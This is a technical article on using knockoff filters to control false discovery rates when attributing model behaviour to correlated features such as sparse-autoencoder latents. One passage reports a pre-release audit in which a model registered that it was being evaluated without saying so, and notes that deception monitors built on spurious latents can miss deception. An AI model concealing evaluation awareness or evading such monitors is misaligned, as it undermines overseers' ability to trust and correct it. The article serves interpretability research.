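# Using knockoffs to control false discoveries in feature attribution when features are correlated and their distribution is unknown

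## False discoveries among the features a model is said to use

Feature attribution is machine-learning research into which features a model's behaviour depends on. A feature is any variable that the behaviour might depend on, such as a word in a prompt, a pixel, a column in a table of patients, or a quantity the model computes internally. Researchers usually score hundreds or thousands of features and report those with high scores. Some of these score high by chance, and others because they are correlated with a feature that does matter. Knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that serve as negative controls, let an analyst limit the expected share of such mistakes among the reported features. Statisticians developed knockoffs for choosing variables in regression, and geneticists adopted them early. Researchers have only recently applied them to the internals of neural networks.

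### Inputs, components and latents

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes occlusion as a pioneering method for attributing a model's prediction to its inputs. The researcher covers part of an image with a grey square and records how much the prediction changes. Researchers apply much the same techniques to a model's internal components, such as single neurons, attention heads (the units that carry information from one word position to another) and whole layers.

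In the strict sense, attribution splits one prediction into a contribution from each feature. Knockoffs are used to find which features carry information about an outcome across a whole data set, such as whether each of several thousand film reviews is favourable. In both cases, the scores mostly measure association. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the scores are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that hold even less often.

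The internal features that matter most for what follows come from sparse autoencoders. At every layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a vector of activations, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Single entries in the list often respond to unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to rewrite it, and this network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder takes the activations $x$ and computes a much longer list $f(x)$, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each entry. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

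$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|f(x)\|_1,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The left-hand term grows when the reconstruction is poor. The right-hand term adds up the absolute values of the entries in $f(x)$, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them active. Each entry is a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied this recipe to models such as Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still relies on the same pairing of reconstruction and sparsity.

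Researchers assign a meaning to a latent only after training, by collecting the inputs on which it is most active or by intervening on the model along the latent's decoder direction, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. The training objective contains no term for sentiment, deception or any other behaviour, so the claim that a latent matters for one of these needs separate evidence. Some researchers doubt that a second network is necessary at all. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are mostly legible. The statistical problem is the same for neurons, since there are thousands of those too.

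False discoveries matter because developers now use interpretability tools to oversee their models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned toward present-day safety work, including catching misaligned behaviour as it happens in training and deployment, partly because more of a model's reasoning now takes place without appearing in its written output. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such a tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model registered that it was being evaluated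 but did not say so, and the team checked these findings with independent methods. If a monitor relies on a latent that merely accompanied deception in the test data, it will miss deception that occurs without that latent, and its results on the test data will not reveal the problem.

### Many tests at once

Suppose an analyst has 512 latents, none of which is related to whether a film review is favourable. The analyst tests each one for correlation with the reviews' labels and counts it as a hit if its p-value falls below 0.05. Each latent has a 5% chance of passing, so the analyst should expect 512 × 0.05 = 25.6 hits, all false. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting no hits is about four in a trillion. Correlation among the latents makes the number of hits vary more from one data set to the next but leaves the average at 25.6.

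Testing 512 latents is realistic. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) narrowed a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 512 and tested those for a link to sentiment. Testing the whole dictionary at the same cut-off would produce about 1,600 false hits if every latent were irrelevant.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates false discoveries on a real architecture. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose signal "predicted" the emotions shown. They had not corrected for the number of regions tested. The AI version uses the language model BERT with random weights, so the model has learned nothing. When 300 sentences from film reviews are run through the network and summaries of each layer's activations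 are correlated with the sentiment labels, several of the correlations are significant at the 0.05 level.

A correction for multiple testing would remove those hits, and the paper rightly treats them as the easy case. A simple classifier trained on the same random network's activations also predicts sentiment with better than trivial accuracy, and no such correction would remove that result. A random network's activations still carry some information about the input words, so their association with sentiment can be real without showing anything about what the model learned in training.

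The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance cut-off by the number of tests, so with 512 latents each must have a p-value below about 0.0001. This keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5%, but it also misses many latents that matter. It is often too strict for exploratory work, where a researcher with fifty candidates can usually tolerate three or four wrong ones.

### What a false discovery rate bounds

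Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995 to control the share of errors in the list. Suppose an analysis selects $R$ features, of which $V$ are null, meaning for the moment simply that they do not matter. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is

$$\mathrm{FDP}=\frac{V}{\max(R,1)},$$

where the maximum only serves to make the proportion zero when the list is empty. Say that 50 of the 512 latents matter and that testing at 0.05 catches 40 of them. The other 462 contribute about 23 false hits, so the list has 63 entries and an FDP of roughly 37%. The analyst sees the 63 and has no way to see the 23. Power is the expected share of the features that matter which end up on the list, here 40 out of 50, or 80%.

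The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected FDP over repeated analyses, each with fresh data. A procedure controls the FDR at a target level $q$ if the FDR is at most $q$.

Controlling the FDR at $q=0.1$ keeps the false proportion at or below 10% on average, but people often misread it as a guarantee about one particular list. A procedure that returned a flawless list nine times out of ten and an entirely false one the tenth time would have an FDR of exactly 0.1. If every feature is null, any selection is entirely false (an FDP of 1), so control at 0.1 allows the procedure to select something in up to a tenth of analyses. Enkhbayar, who selected 129 latents at $q=0.1$, misreads the guarantee in this way by suggesting researchers can report that at most 10% of them are false.

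Luo, Ebadi and colleagues (2020), in *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion*, ran a knockoff procedure on 1,000 simulated regression problems, each with 1,000 features of which 60 mattered, at a target false discovery rate (FDR) of 0.2. The false discovery proportion (FDP) averaged 0.198 but went well above 0.2 in individual runs. The gap between the FDP and the target tends to be largest for short lists. *Bounding the FDP in competition-based control of the FDR* (2023) likens controlling the FDR at a given level to bounding the FDP with only 50% confidence, which is weak assurance for a researcher who has one data set and will publish one list.

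Luo and colleagues devised a procedure with a stronger guarantee, which keeps the FDP itself below a chosen level with, say, 95% confidence. In their simulations of mass spectrometry, a technique for identifying the proteins in a sample, the procedure lost a median of 3.6% of the true discoveries. The loss varied much more in their regression and genetics examples.

### Marginal and conditional association

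So far we have used "matters" loosely. When features are correlated, we have to choose what it means, and an example with three variables is enough to show why.

Suppose the response $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus independent random noise, each with variance 1, and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$ but no influence on $Y$. For example, $X_1$ might be a latent that is active on insults, $X_2$ a latent that is active on exclamation marks, and $Y$ a rating of how hostile a message is. The correlation with $Y$ is 0.71 for $X_1$ and 0.57 for $X_2$. The second correlation is a marginal association, meaning that it relates $X_2$ to $Y$ while ignoring everything else. With a hundred messages, it will pass almost any test. Correcting for multiple testing will not remove it, because the association is real and not due to chance, and more data will only strengthen the evidence for it.

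Conditional association is association among cases that share the same values of the other features. Among messages with the same value of $X_1$, knowing $X_2$ does not improve a guess at $Y$. From here on, a null feature is one that is independent of the response given all the other features, so $X_2$ is null. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) warn in *Panning for Gold*, the paper that gave knockoffs their modern form, that when features are correlated, marginal tests will turn up many "discoveries" with no influence on the outcome. They also show that marginal tests can miss features that matter. In their example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two fair coins and $Y$ records whether exactly one of them landed heads. Neither coin has any marginal association with $Y$, though together they determine it.

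Regression with all the features in one model is the standard way to get at conditional association. With hundreds or thousands of features, analysts generally use sparse regression, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero and selects the rest. The best-known version is the lasso. Given a table of features $X$ and responses $y$, it picks the coefficients $b$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\|y-Xb\|_2^2+\lambda\|b\|_1,$$

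using the same kind of penalty that makes an autoencoder sparse. A large $\lambda$ lets in only a few features, and lowering it admits more. In the three-variable example, a regression with enough data and a mild penalty gives $X_1$ a coefficient near 1 and $X_2$ one near 0.

The lasso does not control the proportion of false features among those it selects. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) tested it under conditions that should be easy: 1,010 observations and 1,000 independent features, of which 200 had a coefficient of 4 against noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary least squares almost certainly ranks all 200 true features above the rest. But when the lasso had selected half of the true features, over 8% of its selections were false, and when it had selected all of them, 19% were false. Over 100 repetitions, the first false feature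 entered after about 32 true ones on average. The paper attributes these errors to the lasso's penalty, which shrinks the true coefficients and so leaves part of their effect unexplained. The unexplained part acts like extra noise, which null features can match by chance.

The obvious remedy, applying Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to a p-value for each feature's conditional association, is difficult because valid p-values of this kind are hard to get. Candès and colleagues point out that even for logistic regression, the usual model for a yes-or-no response, the textbook p-values can be far off, and that when features outnumber observations it is not clear how to compute any.

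### A synthetic copy for every feature

Knockoffs avoid the need for p-values by giving each feature a control. The analyst generates a synthetic copy of every feature without looking at the response. Each copy has the same relations to the other features as its original, so if a feature correlates with an important one, its copy correlates with that important feature just as strongly. The analyst then fits one model to the originals and copies together and compares each feature's score with its copy's. A feature that carries information of its own about the response should usually score higher than its copy, while a null feature is equally likely to score higher or lower. The number of copies that outscore their originals by more than a threshold therefore estimates how many null features outscore their copies by that much. The analyst raises the threshold until this estimate is a small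 enough fraction of the number of features selected. Mass spectrometrists had already used a cruder version of this method for years, with decoy peptides made by shuffling or reversing real ones.

One difficulty in using this method on a neural network is that making proper copies requires the joint distribution of the features, which means all the ways they vary together and not only their correlations. Candès and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a lot about the features and little about how the response depends on them, while classical regression does the reverse. Their approach works well when the distribution is known by design, as in a genetic crossing experiment or a study of a climate simulator whose inputs the researcher draws at random. But nobody knows the distribution of the prompts that people write. The distribution of an autoencoder's latents is even harder to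 specify, because they are zero most of the time and their other values depend on what the network learned in training. In practice the analyst has to estimate the distribution or assume a convenient one, and the proof of FDR control does not cover the error in that step.

The other difficulty is that some real features may be near-copies of each other. If the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the share of $X_2$'s variance that is not shared with $X_1$ falls from 36% to 2%. Only this unshared part can distinguish the two, so an ordinary regression needs about eighteen times as many observations to separate them equally well. If $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, no amount of data can separate them. Each feature is then redundant given the other, so the definition makes both null, including the one that drives $Y$. An autoencoder computes tens of thousands of latents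 from a much shorter activation vector, so an analyst can expect strong dependence among them and has to decide what a claim about one latent means when its neighbours carry nearly the same information.

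## Deciding which hypothesis to test

Before making knockoffs, an analyst has to decide what selecting a feature is supposed to show. "This latent matters for hostility" can mean that the latent carries information about whether a message is hostile, beyond what the other latents carry. It can also mean that the model's hostility score depends on the latent, or that the score would change if a researcher altered the latent while the model was running. People often confuse these claims, but one can be true of a feature when another is false.

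Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, suggest defining what would make a feature irrelevant before choosing a method. Knockoffs test whether a feature is independent of a response given the other features. Integrated gradients, a popular attribution method that adds up the slope of a model's output along a path from a reference input, depends only on the fitted function and does not use a response. Comparing the two on a benchmark makes little sense unless both are meant to detect the same kind of irrelevance.

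### One null, two possible responses

Write $X_{-j}$ for all the features except $X_j$. In the notation of Candès and colleagues, a null feature is one for which

$$Y\perp X_j\mid X_{-j},$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The formula leaves the response open, and the choice of response decides what the analysis is about.

If $Y$ is the true label, the null is a statement about the data. Whether it is true doesn't depend on the model when the features are words in a message, and when they are latents it depends on the model only because the model computes them. If the response is instead the model's output, $\hat Y=f(X)$, the null becomes $\hat Y\perp X_j\mid X_{-j}$, which doesn't involve the label.

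The answers can differ greatly, as in the example of the hostile messages, where the rating $Y$ depends only on $X_1$ (insults), and $X_2$ (exclamation marks) is correlated with $X_1$. A model trained to predict $Y$ could still end up computing $f(x)=x_2$ if the training data recorded punctuation accurately and insults badly. This model would seem to work, because its mean squared error is 1.4, compared with 2 for always predicting the average and 1 for the best possible predictor.

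With the rating as the response, $X_1$ is non-null and $X_2$ is null, as before. With the model's output as the response, $X_1$ is null because $X_2$ determines the output exactly, and $X_2$ is non-null because it still varies among messages with the same $X_1$, and the output varies with it. An auditor who used the rating as the response would select insults and might conclude that the model responds to them, when it only counts exclamation marks.

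Knockoffs are suitable when the hypothesis is about the label. Raskutti and colleagues simulated pairs of features in which one feature drove the label and the other was a noisy copy of the first. Plain correlation gave the copies high scores, while knockoffs pushed their scores toward zero. Knockoffs also separated the two kinds of feature better as the sample grew from 50 to 5,000.

Some methods use a trained model to test a hypothesis about the label, which is easy to confuse with a hypothesis about the model's output. *The Holdout Randomization Test for Feature Selection in Black Box Models* (2018) fits a model on one part of the data and evaluates it repeatedly on the rest, but the hypothesis is still that the feature and the label are independent given the other features. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) refers to a feature's importance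 within a black-box model. Its procedure replaces the feature with a synthetic value drawn using only the other features, then compares the model's loss before and after the replacement.

In the hostility example, that comparison would detect neither feature. Replacing $X_1$ has no effect because the model does not use it. Replacing $X_2$ changes individual predictions but not the distribution of the loss, because a fresh draw of $X_2$ given $X_1$ is as informative about the rating as the original. So a test based on loss can miss the only feature the model relies on.

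A loss-based test can still support a claim about the label. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) tests whether the best achievable loss is the same with and without a feature, and proves that it always is under conditional independence. A difference is therefore evidence of conditional dependence. Equal losses imply conditional independence if the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, but not if it is squared error, which can't detect a feature that changes the spread of the response without changing its average.

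### Which question the application needs

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the purpose of an analysis should determine the choice. It considers Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution to the output over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. Computing them requires filling in the features not yet revealed. The observational version draws their values from cases that share the revealed values, while the interventional version draws them regardless of the revealed values.

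A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan default, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the interventional version. But a cancer biologist cares about the genes and hardly at all about the particular model. On real gene-expression data with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the 1,000 genes, the observational version recovered more of the 40.

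The observational version can give credit to a feature the model does not use, which is easy to misread. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index received credit for the predictions even though the model did not include it, because it carries information about waist circumference when waist circumference is hidden. The conditional null avoids this mistake. The four features in the model determine the prediction, so body mass index is null given those features.

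### Changing a feature inside the model

To ask what a change would do, we need different notation. Let $f_{j\leftarrow a}(x)$ be the output on input $x$ when a researcher sets feature $j$ to the value $a$ and lets the rest of the computation run. The ablation null is

$$f_{j\leftarrow a}(X)=f(X)\quad\text{with probability 1},$$

so that setting the feature to $a$ makes no difference on any input that can occur.

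For a model's inputs, this is close to asking whether the output depends on the feature. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that an algorithm's inputs cause its output by construction, whatever the causal relations among the things they measure. For example, typing an exclamation mark can raise a model's hostility score even if exclamation marks don't cause hostility.

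Internal features are harder because the model computes some of them from others. Suppose a later latent $M=A+B$ is the sum of an early latent $A$ and another quantity $B$, and the output equals $M$. An analyst who includes both $A$ and $M$ among the features will find that $A$ is null, because $M$ determines the output. But setting $A$ to zero changes $M$ and therefore the output, so an analyst who wants to steer the model through $A$ would be wrong to discard it. *Null importance* gives the simplest form of this case, a chain in which one variable affects another only through a third.

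Latents can also carry information about a label while having little effect on the model's answer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked the same SAE latents by how heavily a probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer much more often than ablating the same number of latents that ranked high only on the probe's list, or of random latents.

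*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, overwriting the parts of the representation that corresponded to objects flipped predictions, though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from those parts, but overwriting them no longer affected the prediction. A probe's accuracy is not a test of conditional independence, so these experiments do not measure how often knockoffs would mislead. But they do show that it is risky to infer a latent's effect from its relation to a label.

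### Why the model's output makes a poor response

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) explains why running knockoffs with the model's output as the response does not work for a neural network.

When the other features are fixed at some values $x_{-j}$, the output is a function of $X_j$ alone, with no noise. A random variable is independent of a function of itself only if that function is constant, so the null holds only if, for practically every $x_{-j}$, $f(x_j,x_{-j})$ is the same for every value $X_j$ can take. In a densely connected network, almost every input affects the output at least slightly, so the null is false for almost every feature.

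A feature is non-null if it affects the output on any set of inputs with positive probability, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger claim by Burns and colleagues that any change to a feature will alter the output. That claim is not quite right, since many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative, and rounding a score to a yes or no hides small changes.

The argument holds only if $X_j$ still varies when the other features are fixed. If the other features determine $X_j$, it is null however heavily the model uses it. In an example from Candès and colleagues, $X_1$ is Gaussian, $X_2$ is 1 when $X_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the response follows a logistic regression with a coefficient of 1 on each. $X_2$ is null despite its coefficient because $X_1$ determines it. If two features are exact duplicates, both are null for the same reason.

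Raskutti and colleagues prove the general result that, when the response is exactly $f(X)$, the feature $X_j$ is null if and only if $f$ does not depend on it. They assume that $f$ has no jumps or similar irregularities in $x_j$, and that $X_j$ has a positive density over its possible values given the other features. The result holds even when features are highly correlated, as long as the other features leave some variation in $X_j$.

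The model $f(x)=x_1+0.001x_2$ shows why this is a practical problem. Both features are non-null, so there can be no false discoveries, and every procedure has an FDR of zero, including one that selects all the features and one that selects at random. An analyst could truthfully report FDR control at $q=0.1$, but a reader would learn nothing from it about which features have a large effect on the model's output.

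### Ways round the problem

Adding noise to the output lowers power but does not make $X_2$ null. Candès and colleagues prove that in generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, a feature is null exactly when its coefficient is zero, provided that the other features do not perfectly predict it. Under that condition, a feature with a coefficient of 0.001 is not null.

Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the two features again have a correlation of 0.8. A regression needs about 25 messages to put the coefficient of $X_1$ three standard errors from zero, and about 25 million to do the same for $X_2$. A list of features selected using a thousand messages would probably look sensible, but the cut-off for selecting a feature would depend on the sample size and the amount of noise, and the analyst would have chosen neither based on how large an effect must be to matter.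 The same is true when the noise arises naturally, as when a language model samples its next word from its predicted probabilities.

It is more honest to state a minimum effect. One measure is the average variance that $X_j$ contributes to the output when the others are fixed,

$$R_j=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-j})\big],$$

and the null becomes $R_j\le\varepsilon$. In the example, $R_1$ is 0.36 and $R_2$ is 0.00000036, so any reasonable $\varepsilon$ separates them. The analyst should fix $\varepsilon$ in advance, in units that mean something for the model's behaviour. Raskutti and colleagues describe a practice in genomics of ignoring genes whose response falls below a threshold, and observe that if the threshold comes from the power of a statistical test, it shrinks toward zero as the data grow.

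The knockoff guarantee does not carry over to the null hypothesis that a feature's effect is below a threshold, because a feature with a small real effect can score higher than its knockoff more often than it scores lower. The number of features that score lower than their knockoffs can then underestimate the number of selected features whose effects are below the threshold.

Burns and colleagues changed the hypothesis in another way. They ask whether a feature's value on one particular input has a surprising effect compared with values drawn from a distribution $Q$, which the analyst chooses to be uninformative. In its simplest form, their null is

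$$f(X)\overset{d}{=}f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}),\qquad \tilde X_j\sim Q(\,\cdot\mid X_{-j}),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as".

The choice of $Q$ determines which features are null. If $Q$ were the feature's own distribution given the other features, redrawing the feature would leave the distribution of the output unchanged, and every feature would be null, even one that alone determined the output. In one of Burns and colleagues' simulations, a network learned to add up the absolute values of 25 features. Each feature came from a normal distribution centred at 4 with probability 0.3 and otherwise from one centred at 0, and $Q$ was the distribution centred at 0. The network used every feature on every input, but a feature counted as important only where its value had come from the distribution centred at 4, and counted as null where its value was ordinary.

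*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) compares the model's output when a feature keeps its actual value with the output when it takes a random one. For example, it can test whether adding a patient's real age changes the distribution of the predicted risk when the model already has the patient's blood pressure and weight. The analyst can choose which other features to hold fixed. If all of them are fixed, the output with the real age is a single number. The null is then true only if redrawing age never changes that number, so the feature with the coefficient of 0.001 is non-null again.

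Ablation runs into the same trouble if the null is no change whatever, so it too needs a minimum effect, for example

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert f_{j\leftarrow a}(X)-f(X)\rvert\le\varepsilon.$$

With $f(x)=x_1+0.001x_2$ and features centred at zero, setting $X_1$ to zero changes the output by 0.8 on average, compared with 0.0008 for $X_2$. The size of the change also depends on the replacement value $a$. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes using the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss, so that the measured increase in loss reflects the missing information more than a poor choice of constant.

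Ablation is attractive because the researcher can measure the effect directly by running the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat whether the model is sensitive to a feature near a given input as a hypothesis about $f$ itself. They prove that, for reasonably flexible models, methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP (the standard software for Shapley values) cannot in general test this hypothesis better than random guessing. They recommend defining the task concretely and then querying the model many times.

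The remaining option is to test a set of features that does not determine the output. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) tests whether an image classifier's score depends on each of about twenty concepts, such as "tail" or "stick". The classifier works from a representation with several hundred dimensions, so the concepts leave part of the score unexplained, and the null hypothesis can be true. For example, the score for "dog" may be independent of "stick" once "tail" and "paws" are known.

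SAE latents are usually in the same situation. A language model's output also depends on other positions in the text and on whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the latents at one position seldom determine it. The drawback is that a feature may be selected only because it is correlated with something that was not tested. If the analyst of $f(x)=x_2$ had tested $X_1$ alone, $X_1$ would have been non-null purely because it is correlated with $X_2$, the feature the model uses.

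The table sets out what each choice allows an analyst to claim about a selected feature, subject to the error rate of the procedure.

| Question | Response | Null hypothesis | What a selected feature licenses one to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the feature carry information about the label that the others lack? | True label $Y$ | $Y\perp X_j\mid X_{-j}$ | It helps to predict the label in this population even when the other features are known. The model may not use it. |
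| Does the model's output depend on the feature? | Model output $\hat Y=f(X)$ | $R_j\le\varepsilon$, because exact independence is almost always false | The output varies with it by more than $\varepsilon$ when the others are fixed, provided that the list covers all the inputs. |
| Does the feature's value on this input have a surprising effect? | Output on one input | The output has the same distribution when the feature comes from $Q$ | Its value here moved the output unusually far, compared with draws from $Q$. |
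| Does changing the feature inside the model change the output? | Output with and without ablation | Average change of at most $\varepsilon$ | Setting it to $a$ changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$ on average. |

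## Running the knockoff filter when the feature distribution is known

If an analyst has chosen the label as the response and knows the joint distribution of the features exactly, selecting features with knockoffs keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below the target level $q$. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) introduced this procedure, the knockoff filter, for linear regression. Candès and colleagues later adapted it to responses that depend on the features in any way. Unlike the original, their version, model-X knockoffs, requires the feature distribution.

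### Drawing the knockoffs

Write $X=(X_1,\dots,X_p)$ for the features of one case, such as the values of $p$ latents on one film review, and $\tilde X=(\tilde X_1,\dots,\tilde X_p)$ for their knockoffs. The knockoffs must have the swap property, which means that for every set $A$ of features,

$$(X,\tilde X)_{\mathrm{swap}(A)}\overset{d}{=}(X,\tilde X).$$

The left-hand side is the same list of $2p$ variables with each feature in $A$ swapped with its knockoff. For example, with three features and $A=\{2,3\}$, $(X_1,\tilde X_2,\tilde X_3,\tilde X_1,X_2,X_3)$ must have the same distribution as $(X_1,X_2,X_3,\tilde X_1,\tilde X_2,\tilde X_3)$. Someone given the six unlabeled columns could not tell which column in each pair was the original.

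The knockoffs must also be independent of the response given the features, $\tilde X\perp Y\mid X$. This holds if the analyst draws them using only the features.

The swap property settles almost every correlation. The knockoff of $X_j$ must correlate with every other feature, and with every other knockoff, exactly as $X_j$ correlates with that other feature. Only the correlation between a feature and its own knockoff is left open. For Gaussian features this is all there is to arrange, because means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely. Let the features have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $S$ be a diagonal matrix with entries $s_j\ge 0$. Candès and colleagues give features and knockoffs together the covariance matrix

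$$\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma & \Sigma-S\\ \Sigma-S & \Sigma\end{pmatrix},$$

so that the correlation between $X_j$ and its knockoff is $1-s_j$. Given the observed features $x$, the analyst draws the knockoffs from

$$\tilde X\mid X=x\;\sim\;\mathcal N\big(x-S\Sigma^{-1}x,\;\;2S-S\Sigma^{-1}S\big).$$

The entries of $S$ are limited in size because the matrix above must be a valid covariance matrix, meaning that no weighted sum of the variables can have negative variance. This holds exactly when $2\Sigma-S$ is positive semidefinite.

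The two features of the hostile messages, insults and exchamation marks with a correlation of 0.8, show what the constraint does. Let $c$ be the correlation between each feature and its own knockoff. The variance of $X_1-X_2+\tilde X_1-\tilde X_2$ works out at $4c-2.4$, so $c$ must be at least 0.6 and $s$ at most 0.4. Knockoffs uncorrelated with their originals are impossible here. At $s=0.4$ the recipe gives

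$$\tilde X_1=-\tfrac19x_1+\tfrac89x_2+\text{noise with variance }0.356.$$

The knockoff of $X_1$ consists mostly of $X_2$ and noise. It correlates at 0.8 with $X_2$, just as $X_1$ does, and at 0.6 with $X_1$ itself. A larger $s_j$ makes a knockoff easier to tell from its original, which generally increases power, but correlation among the features limits how large $s_j$ can be.

Independent features are easier, since each knockoff can be a fresh draw from its feature's distribution. For dependent features that are not Gaussian, Candès and colleagues draw the knockoffs one after another, each from the distribution of its feature given all the other features and the knockoffs already drawn. They prove that this always produces valid knockoffs, but warn that working out a new conditional distribution at every step can be complicated. Conditioning on the other features alone is not enough. In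 the two-feature example, it gives knockoffs that correlate with each other at only 0.51, while the originals correlate at 0.8, so the swap property fails. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, point to fast algorithms for Markov chains and for hidden Markov models, a standard description of variation along the genome.

Shuffled copies of the features are poor controls, though they take less computation to make than knockoffs. Shuffling the rows of the feature table preserves the columns' correlations with one another and removes any connection with the response, but it also removes their correlations with the original features. Barber and Candès simulated 300 observations of 100 features, each pair with a correlation of 0.3, in which 30 features affected the response. At a target FDR of 20%, shuffled copies led to an FDR of 45.6% over 1,000 trials, compared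 with 12.3% for knockoffs. The 70 null features looked important because they were correlated with the 30 that affected the response, while their shuffled copies had no such correlation.

### Scoring features against their knockoffs

The analyst fits one model to all $2p$ columns and computes from it an importance score $Z_j$ for each feature and $\tilde Z_j$ for its knockoff. Swapping the columns $X_j$ and $\tilde X_j$ must swap their two scores and leave the other scores unchanged. The feature statistic is $W_j=f(Z_j,\tilde Z_j)$, where $f$ is antisymmetric, meaning $f(u,v)=-f(v,u)$. The simplest choice is the difference, $W_j=Z_j-\tilde Z_j$.

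With the lasso, the scores are the absolute values of the fitted coefficients, and

$$W_j=|\hat b_j|-|\hat b_{j+p}|,$$

where $\hat b_{j+p}$ is the coefficient of the knockoff. A feature with a coefficient of 0.9 whose knockoff has a coefficient of $-0.2$ gets $W_j=0.7$. For a yes-or-no label, the analyst uses a logistic regression with the same penalty. Barber and Candès had originally recommended another lasso statistic, based on the largest penalty at which each column enters the model: $W_j$ is the larger of the two penalties, with a minus sign if the knockoff entered first. Candès and colleagues found the coefficient difference more powerful across a wide range of simulations, as long as the penalty was the one that minimised the cross-validated error. The more cautious penalty that some software picks by default could reverse the ranking when power was low.

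The importance scores can also come from a nonlinear model, such as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst may fit both a lasso and a forest and keep whichever predicts better in cross-validation, because that choice does not distinguish originals from knockoffs. Candès and colleagues also tried a Bayesian regression, scoring each column by the posterior probability that its coefficient is non-zero. Accurate prior information raised the power. False prior information, like any badly chosen score, could have reduced the number of discoveries but would have left the FDR guarantee intact.

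### Neural networks with paired inputs

A neural network can supply the scores too, though the obvious way of doing it works poorly. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, first fed features and knockoffs together into an ordinary network and found that it often had very little power. They then added a layer in which each feature meets only its own knockoff. Unit $j$ of this layer computes $z_jX_j+\tilde z_j\tilde X_j$, with both weights starting from the same value, and passes the result to a network with two hidden layers. During training the two weights compete. If $w_j$ denotes the combined weight of the paths from unit $j$ to the output, obtained by multiplying the later weight matrices together, the statistic is

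$$W_j=w_j^2\,(z_j^2-\tilde z_j^2).$$

The sign depends only on how the feature compares with its knockoff, and $w_j$ adjusts the size according to how much the rest of the network relies on the pair.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 observations of between 50 and 3,000 correlated Gaussian features at $q=0.2$. In one set of simulations, the response was a cubic function of a weighted sum of ten features. DeepPINK found at least 98% of the ten at every size, with an FDR of at most 0.13. With 200 or more features, the ordinary network found at most 35% of the ten, and with 200 or 400 it found none. When the response was linear, the ordinary network's FDR exceeded the target twice, at 0.29 and 0.21, although Lu and colleagues describe it as controlled. They drew the knockoffs using an estimate of the features' covariance, so the theorem did not strictly apply.

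*DeepROCK* (2023) uses the same pairing layer to look for interactions, which are pairs of features that jointly affect the response. It needs its own statistics and selection procedure because the error rate is now the proportion of selected pairs that are false.

Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) omit the pairing layer in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*. They train a network on all $2p$ columns over a range of penalties, record the largest penalty at which each first-layer weight stays nonzero, and add up these values for each column. Because training is random, they repeat the procedure ten times and keep the features selected in at least half of the runs. On data with 100 independent features, of which 33 mattered, this method selected 26 of the 33 and no irrelevant features at $q=0.1$. DeepPINK selected three features on the same data,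 two of which were irrelevant.

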